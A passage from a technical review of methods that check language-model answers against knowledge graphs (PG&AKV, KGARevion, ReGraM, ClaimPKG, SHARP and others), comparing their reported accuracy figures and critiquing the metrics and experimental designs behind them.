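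Sui and colleagues reasonably consider it unlikely that a graph like Wikidata, which volunteers constantly update, would be half wrong. But their result is less reassuring for a procedure that checks individual claims. In their tests, the model read the facts as background for a long answer, so it could ignore a strange one, and a single error affected only a small part of the score. When a verifier compares (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai) with one stored birthplace, an error in that entry may decide the whole answer. Real errors are also likely to be more believable than random ones, and therefore harder for a model to reject.

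### Combining several knowledge bases

A second knowledge base can fill some of the gaps in the first and expose some of its errors. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose published a design for this in April 2026, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, but have not yet built it. The program would search general and specialist graphs for each claim in an answer and label the claim as supported, unsupported or uncertain. It would cite a source for supported claims and correct unsupported ones. For uncertain claims, it would warn the user and estimate plausibility from the claim's similarity in meaning and structure to facts in the graphs.

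The design also separates factual claims from opinions. In an example from Dolci and colleagues, an answer about microwave ovens ends by calling them the best kitchen appliance. No graph could verify that opinion, so the program would check such statements for bias and one-sidedness instead.

A second graph helps more when it differs more from the first. If two graphs each contain 60% of the relevant facts and their gaps are unrelated, together they contain 84%, because only 40% of 40% is missing from both. In the example with 100 candidates, that would raise the number of supported true claims from 42 to about 59. The real gain would probably be smaller, since obscure subjects tend to be missing from every graph. DBpedia and Wikidata also both draw on Wikipedia, so they may contain the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

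When two graphs disagree, the program needs a basis for choosing between them. If one lists the M2 chip for the Vision Pro and the other lists the M5, the dates on the statements would show that both are correct, for different models of the headset. Without dates, the program should give both chips and label the answer uncertain.

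## What checking does to the accuracy of answers

Most tests of these methods score the final answer, not the facts used to reach it. A better score can come from verification, from having the model write its facts down first, or from giving the model more to read. Researchers have to remove one step at a time and rerun the test to separate these causes.

### PG&AKV with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Liu and colleagues tested PG&AKV in early 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They used three sets of questions: SimpleQuestions, where each question needs one fact; QALD-10, where questions often need several; and their own 50 Nature Questions, some of which are open-ended. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 of the SimpleQuestions, but GPT-4, which was expensive to run, on only 150.

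The table compares PG&AKV with four simpler methods. In those four, the model answered directly, reasoned step by step, took a vote among three of its answers, or received triples found by searching with the question. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows a word-overlap score from 0 to 100.

| Model and method | SimpleQuestions | QALD-10 | Nature Questions |
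|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 20.2 | 38.7 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 22.0 | 40.5 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5, vote of three | 21.2 | 41.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5, search with question | 27.5 | 34.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5, PG&AKV | 34.3 | 48.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 29.9 | 44.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 32.2 | 48.9 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4, vote of three | 36.0 | 48.9 | – |
| GPT-4, search with question | 31.3 | 46.2 | 27.0 |
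| GPT-4, PG&AKV | 40.0 | 56.5 | 39.2 |

PG&AKV scored highest with both models on all three datasets. On QALD-10, GPT-3.5 with PG&AKV did about as well as GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning alone.

Liu and colleagues also compare PG&AKV's QALD-10 result for GPT-4 with the 54.7% that Think-on-Graph reached with the same model. PG&AKV scored only 1.8 points higher, and it searched a part of Wikidata that the team had extracted to suit the questions, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

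### Gains that don't match the table

On QALD-10, PG&AKV beat the best alternative by 7.5 points with GPT-3.5 and 7.6 with GPT-4, consistent with the abstract's minimum improvement of 7.5 points on questions with precise answers. On SimpleQuestions, its leads fell below that minimum, at 6.8 points with GPT-3.5 and 4.0 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 lead amounts to six questions out of 150 and could easily be chance. The GPT-3.5 lead is much more secure because it was measured on 1,000 questions.

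In the text, Liu and colleagues report gains of 10.9 and 5.3 points on SimpleQuestions. The larger figure may come from the run in which PG&AKV scored 38.2 with Freebase instead of 34.3, which would put it 10.7 points ahead of the best alternative. PG&AKV is ahead in all of these results, but the size of its advantage on one-fact questions is uncertain by about four points.

The abstract of the March 2025 revision repeats the 7.5 and a minimum gain of 11.5 on open questions, so the headline results didn't change. Liu and colleagues add there that PG&AKV gains at least 3.5% when it uses a graph other than the one the questions came from. That figure matches the gain for GPT-3.5 on Nature Questions with Freebase, where its score for word overlap, not accuracy, rose 3.5 points, from 23.2 to 26.7.

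On SimpleQuestions, PG&AKV scored 28.1 when it used Wikidata instead of Freebase. A search with the question alone, presumably in Freebase, scored 27.5, so the right graph mattered about as much as the better method for these questions.

### What ROUGE-L rewards

The open questions have no single correct answer, so Liu and colleagues wrote three reference answers for each and used ROUGE-L, a measure that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for judging summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, though other words may come in between. If that series has L words, then

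precision = L / words in the model's answer

recall = L / words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scoring answers by word overlap can rank a false answer above a true one. Suppose the reference answer is "Yao Ming was born in Shanghai". The false answer "Yao Ming was born in Beijing" matches five of the six words and scores 83 out of 100. The true answer "Shanghai" scores only 29, because it has perfect precision but a recall of one in six.

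ROUGE-L also rewards additions. If the reference is "Alan Turing, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky" and the model names only Turing and McCarthy, its answer scores 80. Adding Minsky raises the score to 100, although the shorter answer contained no error. The addition may well help someone who wanted a full list, but it doesn't correct a hallucination. An increase in ROUGE-L can therefore mean fewer errors, more facts or wording closer to the reference.

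### Writing the facts and checking them

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether verification helped at all, since writing the pseudo-graph might by itself bring out facts that the model already had. They had each model answer from its unchecked pseudo-graph and compared the results:

| Model and test set | Step by step | Unchecked pseudo-graph | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, QALD-10 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.6 |
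| GPT-4, QALD-10 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5, Nature Questions | 23.2 | 24.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4, Nature Questions | 27.7 | 24.4 | 39.2 |

On QALD-10, writing down the facts added 3.9 points for GPT-3.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4 before any checking. Verification added another 4.2 and 2.6 points, about half of GPT-3.5's total gain and a third of GPT-4's. GPT-4's 2.6 points represent only about ten questions, because the English test set has a few hundred. That is the net gain after subtracting the correct answers that verification made wrong.

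The open questions show the opposite pattern. The unchecked pseudo-graph barely changed GPT-3.5's score and lowered GPT-4's by 3.3 points, but verification then added 13.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.8 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model writing a pseudo-graph tends to include only high-confidence facts, which leaves the answer incomplete. If so, a large part of the later increase probably comes from facts that the search added. The editing prompt includes an instruction to add missing content, and doing so raises the ROUGE-L score.

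The results with Freebase, which has little on recent subjects, fit this explanation. Using the same procedure, GPT-3.5 scored 26.7 on the open questions with Freebase and 37.5 with Wikidata. The Freebase score was only 2.4 points higher than the score with the unchecked pseudo-graph.

Giving the model the retrieved facts without its own candidates would have shown how much of PG&AKV's advantage came from correcting the candidates. A comparison with searching by the question can't show this, because that search retrieves different facts. A person could also have counted the false statements in 50 pairs of answers in an afternoon or two.

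### Chain-of-Knowledge and the value of a second try

Wang and colleagues tested Chain-of-Knowledge mostly on common-sense and factual questions, many of them multiple-choice. These questions don't depend on obscure facts the way QALD-10's do. The table gives the percentage of questions GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly. "Checked" means with F²-Verification, and "vote" means the model answered ten times and its most common answer was used.

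| Test | Step by step | With triples | Triples, checked | Triples, vote | Triples, vote and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.6 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| ARC-c | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Sports | 84.0 | 85.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| BoolQ | 65.1 | 67.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
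| Last letters | 73.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 69.7 |

Checking added between 0.7 and 2.3 points for this model, and between 0.9 and 3.1 for the older text-davinci-002. The gains are small but consistent across the tests.

Voting, which uses no knowledge base, did better than checking on all seven tests. When Wang and colleagues combined the two, checking raised voting's score by at most 1.6 points and slightly lowered it on ARC-c. F²-Verification has the model rethink an answer that fails the check, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts and not from the facts. Sending the same answers back without any facts would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

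In the last-letters test, the model has to join the final letters of several words. For this unusual task, Wang and colleagues built a knowledge base from the words in Wiktionary. Its entries, such as (system, last letter, m), come close to full coverage. Even so, checking added only 2.3 points, and accuracy stayed below that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It's unclear why, but the model may have given the right letters in its triples and then joined them wrongly, an error that looking up each triple can't detect.

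Wang and colleagues also tested how much the content of their worked examples mattered. They replaced a growing share of the evidence triples in these examples with random ones from the knowledge base, until all of them were wrong. Accuracy on five tasks fell only slightly.

Worked examples from an unrelated subject still worked fairly well. When they came from a set of school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 66.6% to 61.4% on StrategyQA. The same comparison covers OpenBookQA and ARC-c, but its starting scores for them, 59.4% and 48.9%, are far below the 73.9% and 71.1% in the main results, so those two columns are probably mislabelled.

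False candidates could still be harmful. The random triples were in the examples, where they weren't presented as facts about the new question.

### KGARevion: unchecked triples can do harm

Su and colleagues tested KGARevion, with all its steps and with some removed, on seven sets of medical questions. The table below gives the multiple-choice results, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from July 2024. The last column is for runs that allowed one round of revision.

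| Test | Plain model | Unchecked triples | Reviewed | Reviewed and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| MedQA | 56.3 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| BioASQ | 68.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 29.8 | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.7 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 40.9 |

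On MedDDx-Basic, unchecked triples cut accuracy from 43.4% to 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Reviewing the triples recovered most of the loss, but accuracy was still lower than without triples. It rose above the plain model's accuracy only when revision was added.

The likely cause is that KGARevion has the model write triples for every option, including three wrong ones that in MedDDx closely resemble the right answer. Su and colleagues' results without options support this explanation. These are simple averages over the seven tests:

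| Llama 3.1 8B | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| Unchecked triples | 49.4 | 54.3 |
| Reviewed | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Reviewed and revised | 58.3 | 57.7 |

When the questions came with answer options, writing the triples lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while reviewing them added 3.2 and revising them 5.7. Without options, writing the triples added 7.0 points, reviewing them 2.7 and revising them 0.7. PG&AKV's results on QALD-10, where the questions also have no options, resemble this second set. So whether checking looks essential or merely useful depends a good deal on how many bad candidates the first step produces.

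It is harder to explain why revision helps so much on questions with answer options, since the model receives only the verdict that a triple failed, not the correct fact. Perhaps the model uses the verdicts as clues. If the classifier keeps rejecting the triples for one option and accepts those for another, this suggests that the second option is correct, even if the individual facts are of little use.

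Su and colleagues write that the Review step improves average accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 9%. This is an average relative increase, and for Llama 3.1 the gain is only 3.2 percentage points. The relative increase comes mostly from MedDDx-Basic, where accuracy rose by nearly a third, from 29.8% to 39.2%.

The KGARevion paper's comparison with rival methods also slightly favors KGARevion, because it reports results with one, two and three rounds of revision and, for most tests, uses the best of the three. A user would have to choose the number of rounds before seeing the answers. On MedDDx-Expert, KGARevion's best result leads the strongest rival, a retrieval system called KG-RAG, by 5.6 points. With one round, the lead is 1.8 points.

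Another of their experiments raises doubts about multiple-choice scores in general. Changing the order of the options shifted the plain Llama 3.1's accuracy by 16.0% on average, more than twice the improvement from KGARevion. KGARevion was much less sensitive. Changing the labels from A–D to E–H shifted its accuracy by 3.9%, compared with 12.9% for the plain model. This stability is valuable in itself and comes partly from considering each option separately. But when the baseline shifts this much, a gain of a few points is hard to interpret.

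### Questions that come from the knowledge graph

The MedDDx questions and answers come from STaRK-Prime, a 2024 dataset that Shirley Wu and colleagues built from PrimeKG. They selected entries in the graph, then had a language model write questions from each entry's connections and description. KGARevion's classifier was also trained to judge triples from PrimeKG, so its training data probably included many of the facts behind the MedDDx answers.

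This is fair, because a knowledge base is supposed to contain the answers, but it means that MedDDx tests the method with nearly ideal coverage. With one round of revision, KGARevion improved on the plain model by an average of 8.0 points on the three MedDDx sets and 5.3 points on the other four, whose questions come from medical exams and research papers. The 5.3-point gain is still respectable, and it is the better guide to ordinary medical questions.

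Su and colleagues found a similar gain on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions on African healthcare released after the models they tested. KGARevion raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by 5.2 points from 55.5%, and GPT-4-Turbo's by 4.6 points from 65.0%. Llama 3.1, the smaller model, still scored lower with checking than GPT-4-Turbo did without it.

### A rerun with lower scores

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that ReGraM beat KGARevion by an average of 8.0 points across seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They ran both methods themselves, with Llama 3.1 8B and PrimeKG. Their KGARevion scores were much lower than the original ones on the six sets that also appear in Su and colleagues' main results. The original figures below are for one round of revision.

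| Test | Plain model, original paper | KGARevion, original paper | KGARevion, rerun | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| MedQA | 56.3 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| PubMedQA | 59.6 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 64.9 |
| MedDDx-Basic | 43.4 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 47.1 |
| MedDDx-Intermediate | 36.8 | 45.7 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| MedDDx-Expert | 30.6 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 45.9 |

The rerun scores 7 to 11 points below the original on every set, a gap about as large as ReGraM's lead. ReGraM beats the original scores only on PubMedQA and MedDDx-Expert.

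Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have trained the classifier for less time, used different prompts, or extracted the chosen option from the model's output differently. They state that both methods ran under identical settings, but settings that suit ReGraM might not suit KGARevion. They also expanded the descriptions of PrimeKG's relations for ReGraM, while KGARevion apparently kept the original ones, so ReGraM had better wording for finding and using the same facts.

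The rerun has no score for Llama 3.1 on its own, which is a more serious omission. If the plain model's scores from the original paper apply, KGARevion made the model worse on five of the six sets in the rerun. ReGraM would be about 2 points below the plain model on MMLU-Med and MedQA, and 15 points above it on MedDDx-Expert. The largest benefit would again be on questions that come from the graph. However, comparing scores across two laboratories is risky, especially when one method's scores already differ by ten points between them.

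ReGraM's ablation doesn't fully support its design either. Lee and colleagues conclude that the relation weights and the splitting of questions are both essential for factual consistency. On multiple-choice questions, both improved accuracy on MedDDx-Expert, but removing either one raised accuracy on the other three sets in that experiment. Removing the weights, for example, raised it from 54.4% to 56.5% on MedQA and from 64.9% to 67.3% on PubMedQA. Some of the figures for splitting are inconsistent. For PubMedQA, the table gives 67.3% without splitting, but it also gives a difference of 5.0 points from the full system's 64.9%, which would mean 69.9%.

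The Reviewer, ReGraM's trained verifier, seems to improve accuracy modestly. Average accuracy on short-answer questions was 36.0% with it and 33.2% without it. Lee and colleagues describe these figures as averages over four question sets, but 36.0% matches their average over seven, and the four they name would average about 45%.

A language model, GPT-4o, also graded these short answers. It rated how closely each answer matched the reference, and a rating of at least 0.8 counted as correct. The grading method strongly affects the scores. KGARevion's score on MedDDx-Basic without options is 46.9% in Su and colleagues' paper and 10.2% in Lee and colleagues', and differences in training are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

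### Would current models benefit?

None of the four papers tests a model released after July 2024. The most recent model is Llama 3.1 8B, which ReGraM uses. In the existing results, stronger models usually gained less. The table shows percentage points gained over step-by-step prompting for PG&AKV and Chain-of-Knowledge, and over the plain model for KGARevion. The Chain-of-Knowledge figures include the effect of writing triples but not of F²-Verification.

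| Method and test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| PG&AKV, SimpleQuestions | 12.3 (GPT-3.5) | 7.8 (GPT-4) |
| PG&AKV, QALD-10 | 8.1 (GPT-3.5) | 7.6 (GPT-4) |
| PG&AKV, Nature Questions | 14.3 (GPT-3.5) | 11.5 (GPT-4) |
| Chain-of-Knowledge, average of two tests | 1.4 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1.0 (GPT-4) |
| KGARevion, average of its tests | 7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2 (GPT-4-Turbo) |
| KGARevion, AfriMed-QA | 5.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.6 (GPT-4-Turbo) |

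Some decline is almost inevitable, because a better model leaves fewer errors to correct and has more right answers to lose. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before verification. If verification corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy changes by

c × (1 − a) − s × a

which is positive only while a is below c / (c + s). On QALD-10, GPT-4 corrected about 19% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 11% of its right ones. At those rates, checking would stop helping once the model got 63% of the questions right without it. A model that already answered 80% correctly would have to spoil fewer than 5% of its right answers to gain anything.

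Current models can probably meet that condition more easily than GPT-4 could, since they follow long instructions better and should make fewer careless edits. They may also correct a larger share of their errors when given the evidence. Both changes would raise the break-even point, but nobody has measured either for this procedure.

The benefit of checking also depends on the kind of question. Even a very capable model lacks facts that appeared after its training ended or that exist only in a company's own records, so a knowledge base that contains them should remain useful. On well-known subjects, the benefit has probably shrunk a great deal since 2024. Many current systems can also search the web, so a model with search is a more realistic baseline than one answering from memory.

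## How many fabricated claims are caught

To measure how many fabricated claims a verifier catches, someone has to label individual claims as true or false and compare the labels with the verifier's verdicts. The accuracy of the final answer doesn't measure this. For example, a model asked where Yao Ming was born might write three candidate facts, with the right birthplace but the wrong birth year and height, and answer "Shanghai". That answer is correct whether or not the verifier caught the two false candidates. A score can also rise when there were no fabrications to catch, as when a search adds a missing name to an accurate list.

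### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 30 are false, and a verifier flags 25 of them as false:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| True claims | 7 | 63 | 70 |

Four measures describe how well it did:

precision = false claims flagged / all claims flagged = 18/25 = 72%

recall = false claims flagged / all false claims = 18/30 = 60%

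false alarm rate = true claims flagged / all true claims = 7/70 = 10%

balanced accuracy = (recall + 100% − false alarm rate) / 2 = 75%

Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 81% here. A program that accepted every claim would be 70% accurate, because 70% of the claims are true, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Some studies instead report F1, which combines precision and recall with the same formula as ROUGE-L.

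Precision also depends on how common false claims are. If only 50 claims in 1,000 were false, the same verifier would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 95 true ones. Its precision would drop to 24%, even though its recall and false alarm rate would stay the same.

Liu and colleagues report none of these measures for PG&AKV. The method gives no verdict on individual triples, so to calculate the measures, someone would have to label the pseudo-triples by hand and check which false ones survived the editing. Other researchers have tested verifiers that do give verdicts.

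### ClaimPKG and its pseudo-subgraphs

The closest relative of PG&AKV among these is *ClaimPKG*, which Pham, Nguyen and Bui designed to check a sentence that someone else has written. It labels the sentence "Supported" or "Refuted" and gives a justification, in four steps:

1. A small language model, trained for the task, rewrites the sentence as triples, which form a pseudo-subgraph. It can use only entity names that exist in the graph. If the sentence refers to something without naming it, the model writes a numbered placeholder.
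2. The model produces five versions of the pseudo-subgraph, in case one of them misses something.
3. A program uses these versions to retrieve real triples.
4. A larger, general-purpose model reads the sentence and the retrieved triples and gives the verdict.

The placeholders matter most in the third step. For example, the claim "A basketball player born in Shanghai played for the Houston Rockets" would give the triples (*unknown*, born in, Shanghai) and (*unknown*, played for, Houston Rockets). The program collects everything in the graph linked to Shanghai or the Rockets. For each candidate, it adds up how closely the stored relations match those in the claim. If Yao Ming's birthplace relation scores 0.9 and his team relation 0.8, his total is 1.7, while a Rockets player from Texas gets 0.8. The program then keeps the three best triples for Shanghai and the three best for the Rockets.

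When a triple names both entities, the program looks for the relation between them that is most similar to the one in the triple. If the graph has no direct link, the program puts a placeholder between the two entities and searches for something that connects them.

Pham and colleagues tested ClaimPKG on 2,000 claims from *FactKG* (2023), a collection of about 108,000 true and false claims based on DBpedia. Some claims can be checked against a single triple, while others need a chain of them. Some combine several facts, contain a negation, or state only that something has a certain relation, without naming the other entity. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. All the methods used Llama 3.3 70B as the general-purpose model except GEAR, which uses BERT, a much smaller and older language model.

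| Method | Single triple | Chain | Combination | Existence | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 78.3 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 69.1 |
| KG-GPT | 92.0 | 58.9 | 86.6 | 65.1 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| GEAR | 77.3 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 76.7 |
| ClaimPKG | 90.3 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

ClaimPKG's lead is largest on chains, where the placeholders should help most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ClaimPKG, because KG-GPT and GEAR received the names of the relevant entities while ClaimPKG had to find them.

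Removing the placeholder search cut the average to 65.1%, below the 69.1% that the model reached with no evidence. The model probably treated missing evidence as a sign that a claim was false. Training the small model also helped. When Pham and colleagues replaced it with the untrained 70B model and a few examples, accuracy fell to 77.6%. A trained model with only a billion parameters reached 83.9%. Letting the small model write names that weren't in the graph lowered accuracy by about two points.

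Of 200 wrong verdicts examined, 57 came from missing evidence, 143 from faulty reasoning by the general model, and none from a badly formed pseudo-subgraph. So for these claims, the final judgment was a bigger problem than writing the triples. Writing the triples is harder in PG&AKV because the model has to supply facts from memory instead of rearranging a sentence it can read.

### A simpler verifier does better

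Opsahl (2024), in *Fact or Fiction?*, had already reported 93.5% on FactKG when Pham and colleagues presented ClaimPKG's result as the best. Opsahl trained BERT on FactKG's claims and gave it every triple within one step of each claim's entities. FactKG supplies those entities, which makes retrieval much easier. BERT could also learn from the whole training set what FactKG's false claims tend to look like. It gives no justification for its verdicts. ClaimPKG may still be the better choice for claims that come without a list of entities.

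Opsahl's results also show why recall means little without the false alarm rate. Taken together with the number of true and false claims in the test set, they imply these figures:

| BERT's input | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 83% | 46% |
| Claim and triples | 94% | 7% |

Without evidence, the model caught five in six false claims, but only because it also rejected nearly half of the true ones. The triples mainly helped it accept more true claims.

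These detection rates also depend on the claims coming from the graph. Pham and colleagues tried ClaimPKG with DBpedia on two collections based on Wikipedia text, HoVer and FEVEROUS, and it labelled only 12.5–15.7% of the claims as supported. They left the refuted claims out of the analysis because they couldn't tell a false claim from a gap in DBpedia. Of the claims ClaimPKG accepted, about 29% in HoVer and 16% in FEVEROUS were wrong according to the collections' labels.

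### A verifier that plans its search

SHARP, a verifier for single triples, searches more widely. In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-Max five tools for investigating a triple. The tools return definitions of entities and relations, an entity's stored facts, chains of up to three triples connecting two entities, Wikipedia passages, and web search results.

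The model first drafts a plan from the graph's schema, which defines the kinds of things each relation can connect. It also receives the three most similar cases from a set of 200 hand-corrected investigations. It then alternates between reasoning and using a tool for up to ten rounds, after which it must give a verdict.

One test triple gave *Gliricidia* as the parent taxon of Kemp's thicket rat. The model looked up both names and found that the rat is a mammal and *Gliricidia* is a genus of plants. It found no path between them in the graph and nothing on the web, so it correctly rejected the triple.

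Ma and colleagues drew their test triples from FB15K-237, an extract of Freebase, and from Wikidata5M-Inductive, whose test entities don't appear in its training data. They took three sets of 1,000 triples from each source. They made half of each set false by replacing the subject or object with another of the same type, and checked by hand that the results weren't true. The graph tools never returned the triple under test, so the model couldn't look it up.

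SHARP correctly judged 87.1% of the triples from FB15K-237 and 93.6% of those from Wikidata5M-Inductive. The detection rates below follow from the published scores. ReGraM's Reviewer starts with vectors from RotatE, which scores triples with learned vectors much as TransE does.

| Verifier | FB15K-237: false caught | True rejected | Wikidata5M: false caught | True rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
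| RotatE | 36% | 3% | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max alone | 88% | 35% | 96% | 47% |
| SHARP | 92% | 17% | 98% | 11% |

RotatE accepted most false triples from FB15K-237, and on Wikidata5M it did no better than guessing, because it had no training on those entities. Qwen3-Max caught most false triples without any tools, but it rejected a third to a half of the true ones. As with BERT, evidence helped mainly by reducing these false rejections.

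SHARP's precision would probably be lower in practice than in this test. On FB15K-237, about 84% of the triples it flagged were false, but half of all the test triples were false. If only a quarter were false, roughly the share in GPTKB, precision would fall to about 64%. The false triples were also random substitutions, which may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

Much of SHARP's accuracy depends on sources outside the graph. Without Wikipedia and web search, its accuracy on FB15K-237 fell to 75.7%, slightly below the 76.6% that Qwen3-Max scored alone. Without the planning step, accuracy fell to 77.9%. SHARP also beat a single-pass method that used the same sources, though part of that advantage may come from SHARP's extra computation.

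SHARP sometimes reaches a correct verdict without sufficient evidence. Ma and colleagues read the evidence behind 100 of its correct verdicts and judged it sufficient in 85.

### Checking triples against a supplied text

GraphEval checks whether a text is faithful to a source, so it can't show whether the source is right. In *GraphEval*, Sansford, Richardson and colleagues applied the method to summaries of news articles. Claude 2, a model from 2023, extracts triples from a summary, and a smaller model estimates the probability that each triple conflicts with the article. If any of these probabilities is above 50%, GraphEval flags the whole summary.

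They compared this with giving the smaller model the whole summary at once. The table shows the balanced accuracy of three checking models on three collections of human-labelled summaries.

| Checking model | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM, whole summary | 66.0 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| HHEM, triples | 71.5 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
| TRUE, whole summary | 61.3 | 61.8 | 72.6 |
| TRUE, triples | 72.4 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
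| TrueTeacher, whole summary | 74.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| TrueTeacher, triples | 79.2 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

Triples improved the average, weighted by the size of each collection, by 6.2 points. They made little difference in QAGS-X, where the summaries average 18 words. Sansford and colleagues suggest that such short texts seldom contain several facts to separate, and that converting them into triples may lose some detail.

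This is good evidence for checking claims one at a time, because the checking model and the article were the same in each comparison. But if one flagged triple is enough to flag a whole summary, false alarms become more likely as summaries get longer. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true triples and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of accurate summaries that contain ten triples.

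Sansford and colleagues also had Claude 2 correct the flagged triples and put the corrections back into the summaries. The detector then no longer flagged 54–70% of these summaries. The share actually corrected may be lower, since a claim could be reworded enough to pass the detector and still be wrong.

### Checking without a knowledge base

A model can also check its triples against its own memory. The idea is that it will reproduce a fact it knows more reliably than one it made up. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, tested this with a method called GCA. For (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai), it would set three tasks:

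- **Subject:** The model writes a question whose answer should be Yao Ming, with other facts about him to narrow it down, and then answers the question several times.
- **Relation:** The program hides "born in" and has the model fill the gap between Yao Ming and Shanghai.
- **Object:** The model picks the true triple from a list that also has versions with other cities.

For each task, the program calculates how often the model reproduces the original. It also generates ten more answers to the user's request and compares their triples with those in the first answer. Each triple's score is a weighted sum of the results.

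GCA classified 68.3% of 300 ChatGPT-written encyclopedia articles correctly, compared with 65.7% for the best of six other methods. GCA's F1 score for finding articles with hallucinations was 55.4. Removing the subject task lowered F1 the most, to 36.4.

GCA's results on another collection, WikiBio, are higher but less informative. Of WikiBio's 238 passages, 226 contain errors, so a program that flagged every passage would be right 95% of the time. GCA was right 83.2% of the time. Fang and colleagues also tested GCA on a smaller selection of 48 false passages and 12 accurate ones. It was right about 85% of these, only three more passages than a program that flagged everything would get right.

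This kind of check still works where a knowledge graph has no entry, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently, such as always giving Beijing as Yao Ming's birthplace.

### ReGraM's conflicting hallucination results

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report that ReGraM reduced the hallucination rate by 42.9% relative to KGARevion. But that figure comes from the inconsistency score, which averaged 46.2 for KGARevion and 26.4 for ReGraM over seven sets of medical questions. On MedHallu, a separate test of hallucination, 90% of KGARevion's answers and 89% of ReGraM's contained a hallucination.

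Both results can be correct because they measure different things. GPT-4o rates how far each answer conflicts with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inconsistency score is the average rating multiplied by 100. For MedHallu, a judge compares the answer with background information and decides whether the answer contains any unsupported, contradictory or invented content, so an answer with one small fabrication counts the same as one that is entirely false.

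Suppose 90 of 100 answers contain a fabrication and have an average rating of 0.51, while the other ten contain none. The inconsistency score is about 46. If a new method leaves 89 answers with a fabrication but lowers their average rating to 0.30, the score falls to about 27. It falls because the errors are much less serious, even though almost as many answers contain one.

Vaguer answers can also lower the inconsistency score. On MedDDx-Basic, the score fell from 57.5 to 30.5, while the share of correct short answers rose only from 10.2% to 11.3%.

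The table gives the rest of the MedHallu results. Accuracy and similarity compare the answers with the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | KGARevion | ReGraM | ReGraM without Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.0 | 43.5 | 0.0 |
| Similarity | 0.0 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 90% | 89% | 100% |
| Answers with a reasoning error | 100% | 72% | 100% |

ReGraM seems to have answered correctly far more often, but it usually added unsupported claims. If accuracy is the share of correct answers, at least 32.5% of its answers were both correct and partly hallucinated, because the two rates, 43.5% and 89%, add up to 132.5%.

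KGARevion's results are harder to accept, because an average similarity of exactly zero doesn't fit with an accuracy of 10%. The program may have failed to read its answers properly. The zeros for ReGraM without its Reviewer are also suspicious, because on four ordinary short-answer tests it still averaged 33% without the Reviewer, compared with about 45% with it. Lee and colleagues treat the zeros as evidence that the Reviewer is vital for preventing hallucinations, but a technical fault seems at least as likely.

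Med-HALT tests whether a model responds correctly to misleading medical questions. Some questions are nonsensical, some have "none of the above" as the correct option, and others, called false-confidence questions, suggest an answer that may be wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to 300 questions of each kind.

| Test | KGARevion | ReGraM | ReGraM without Reviewer |
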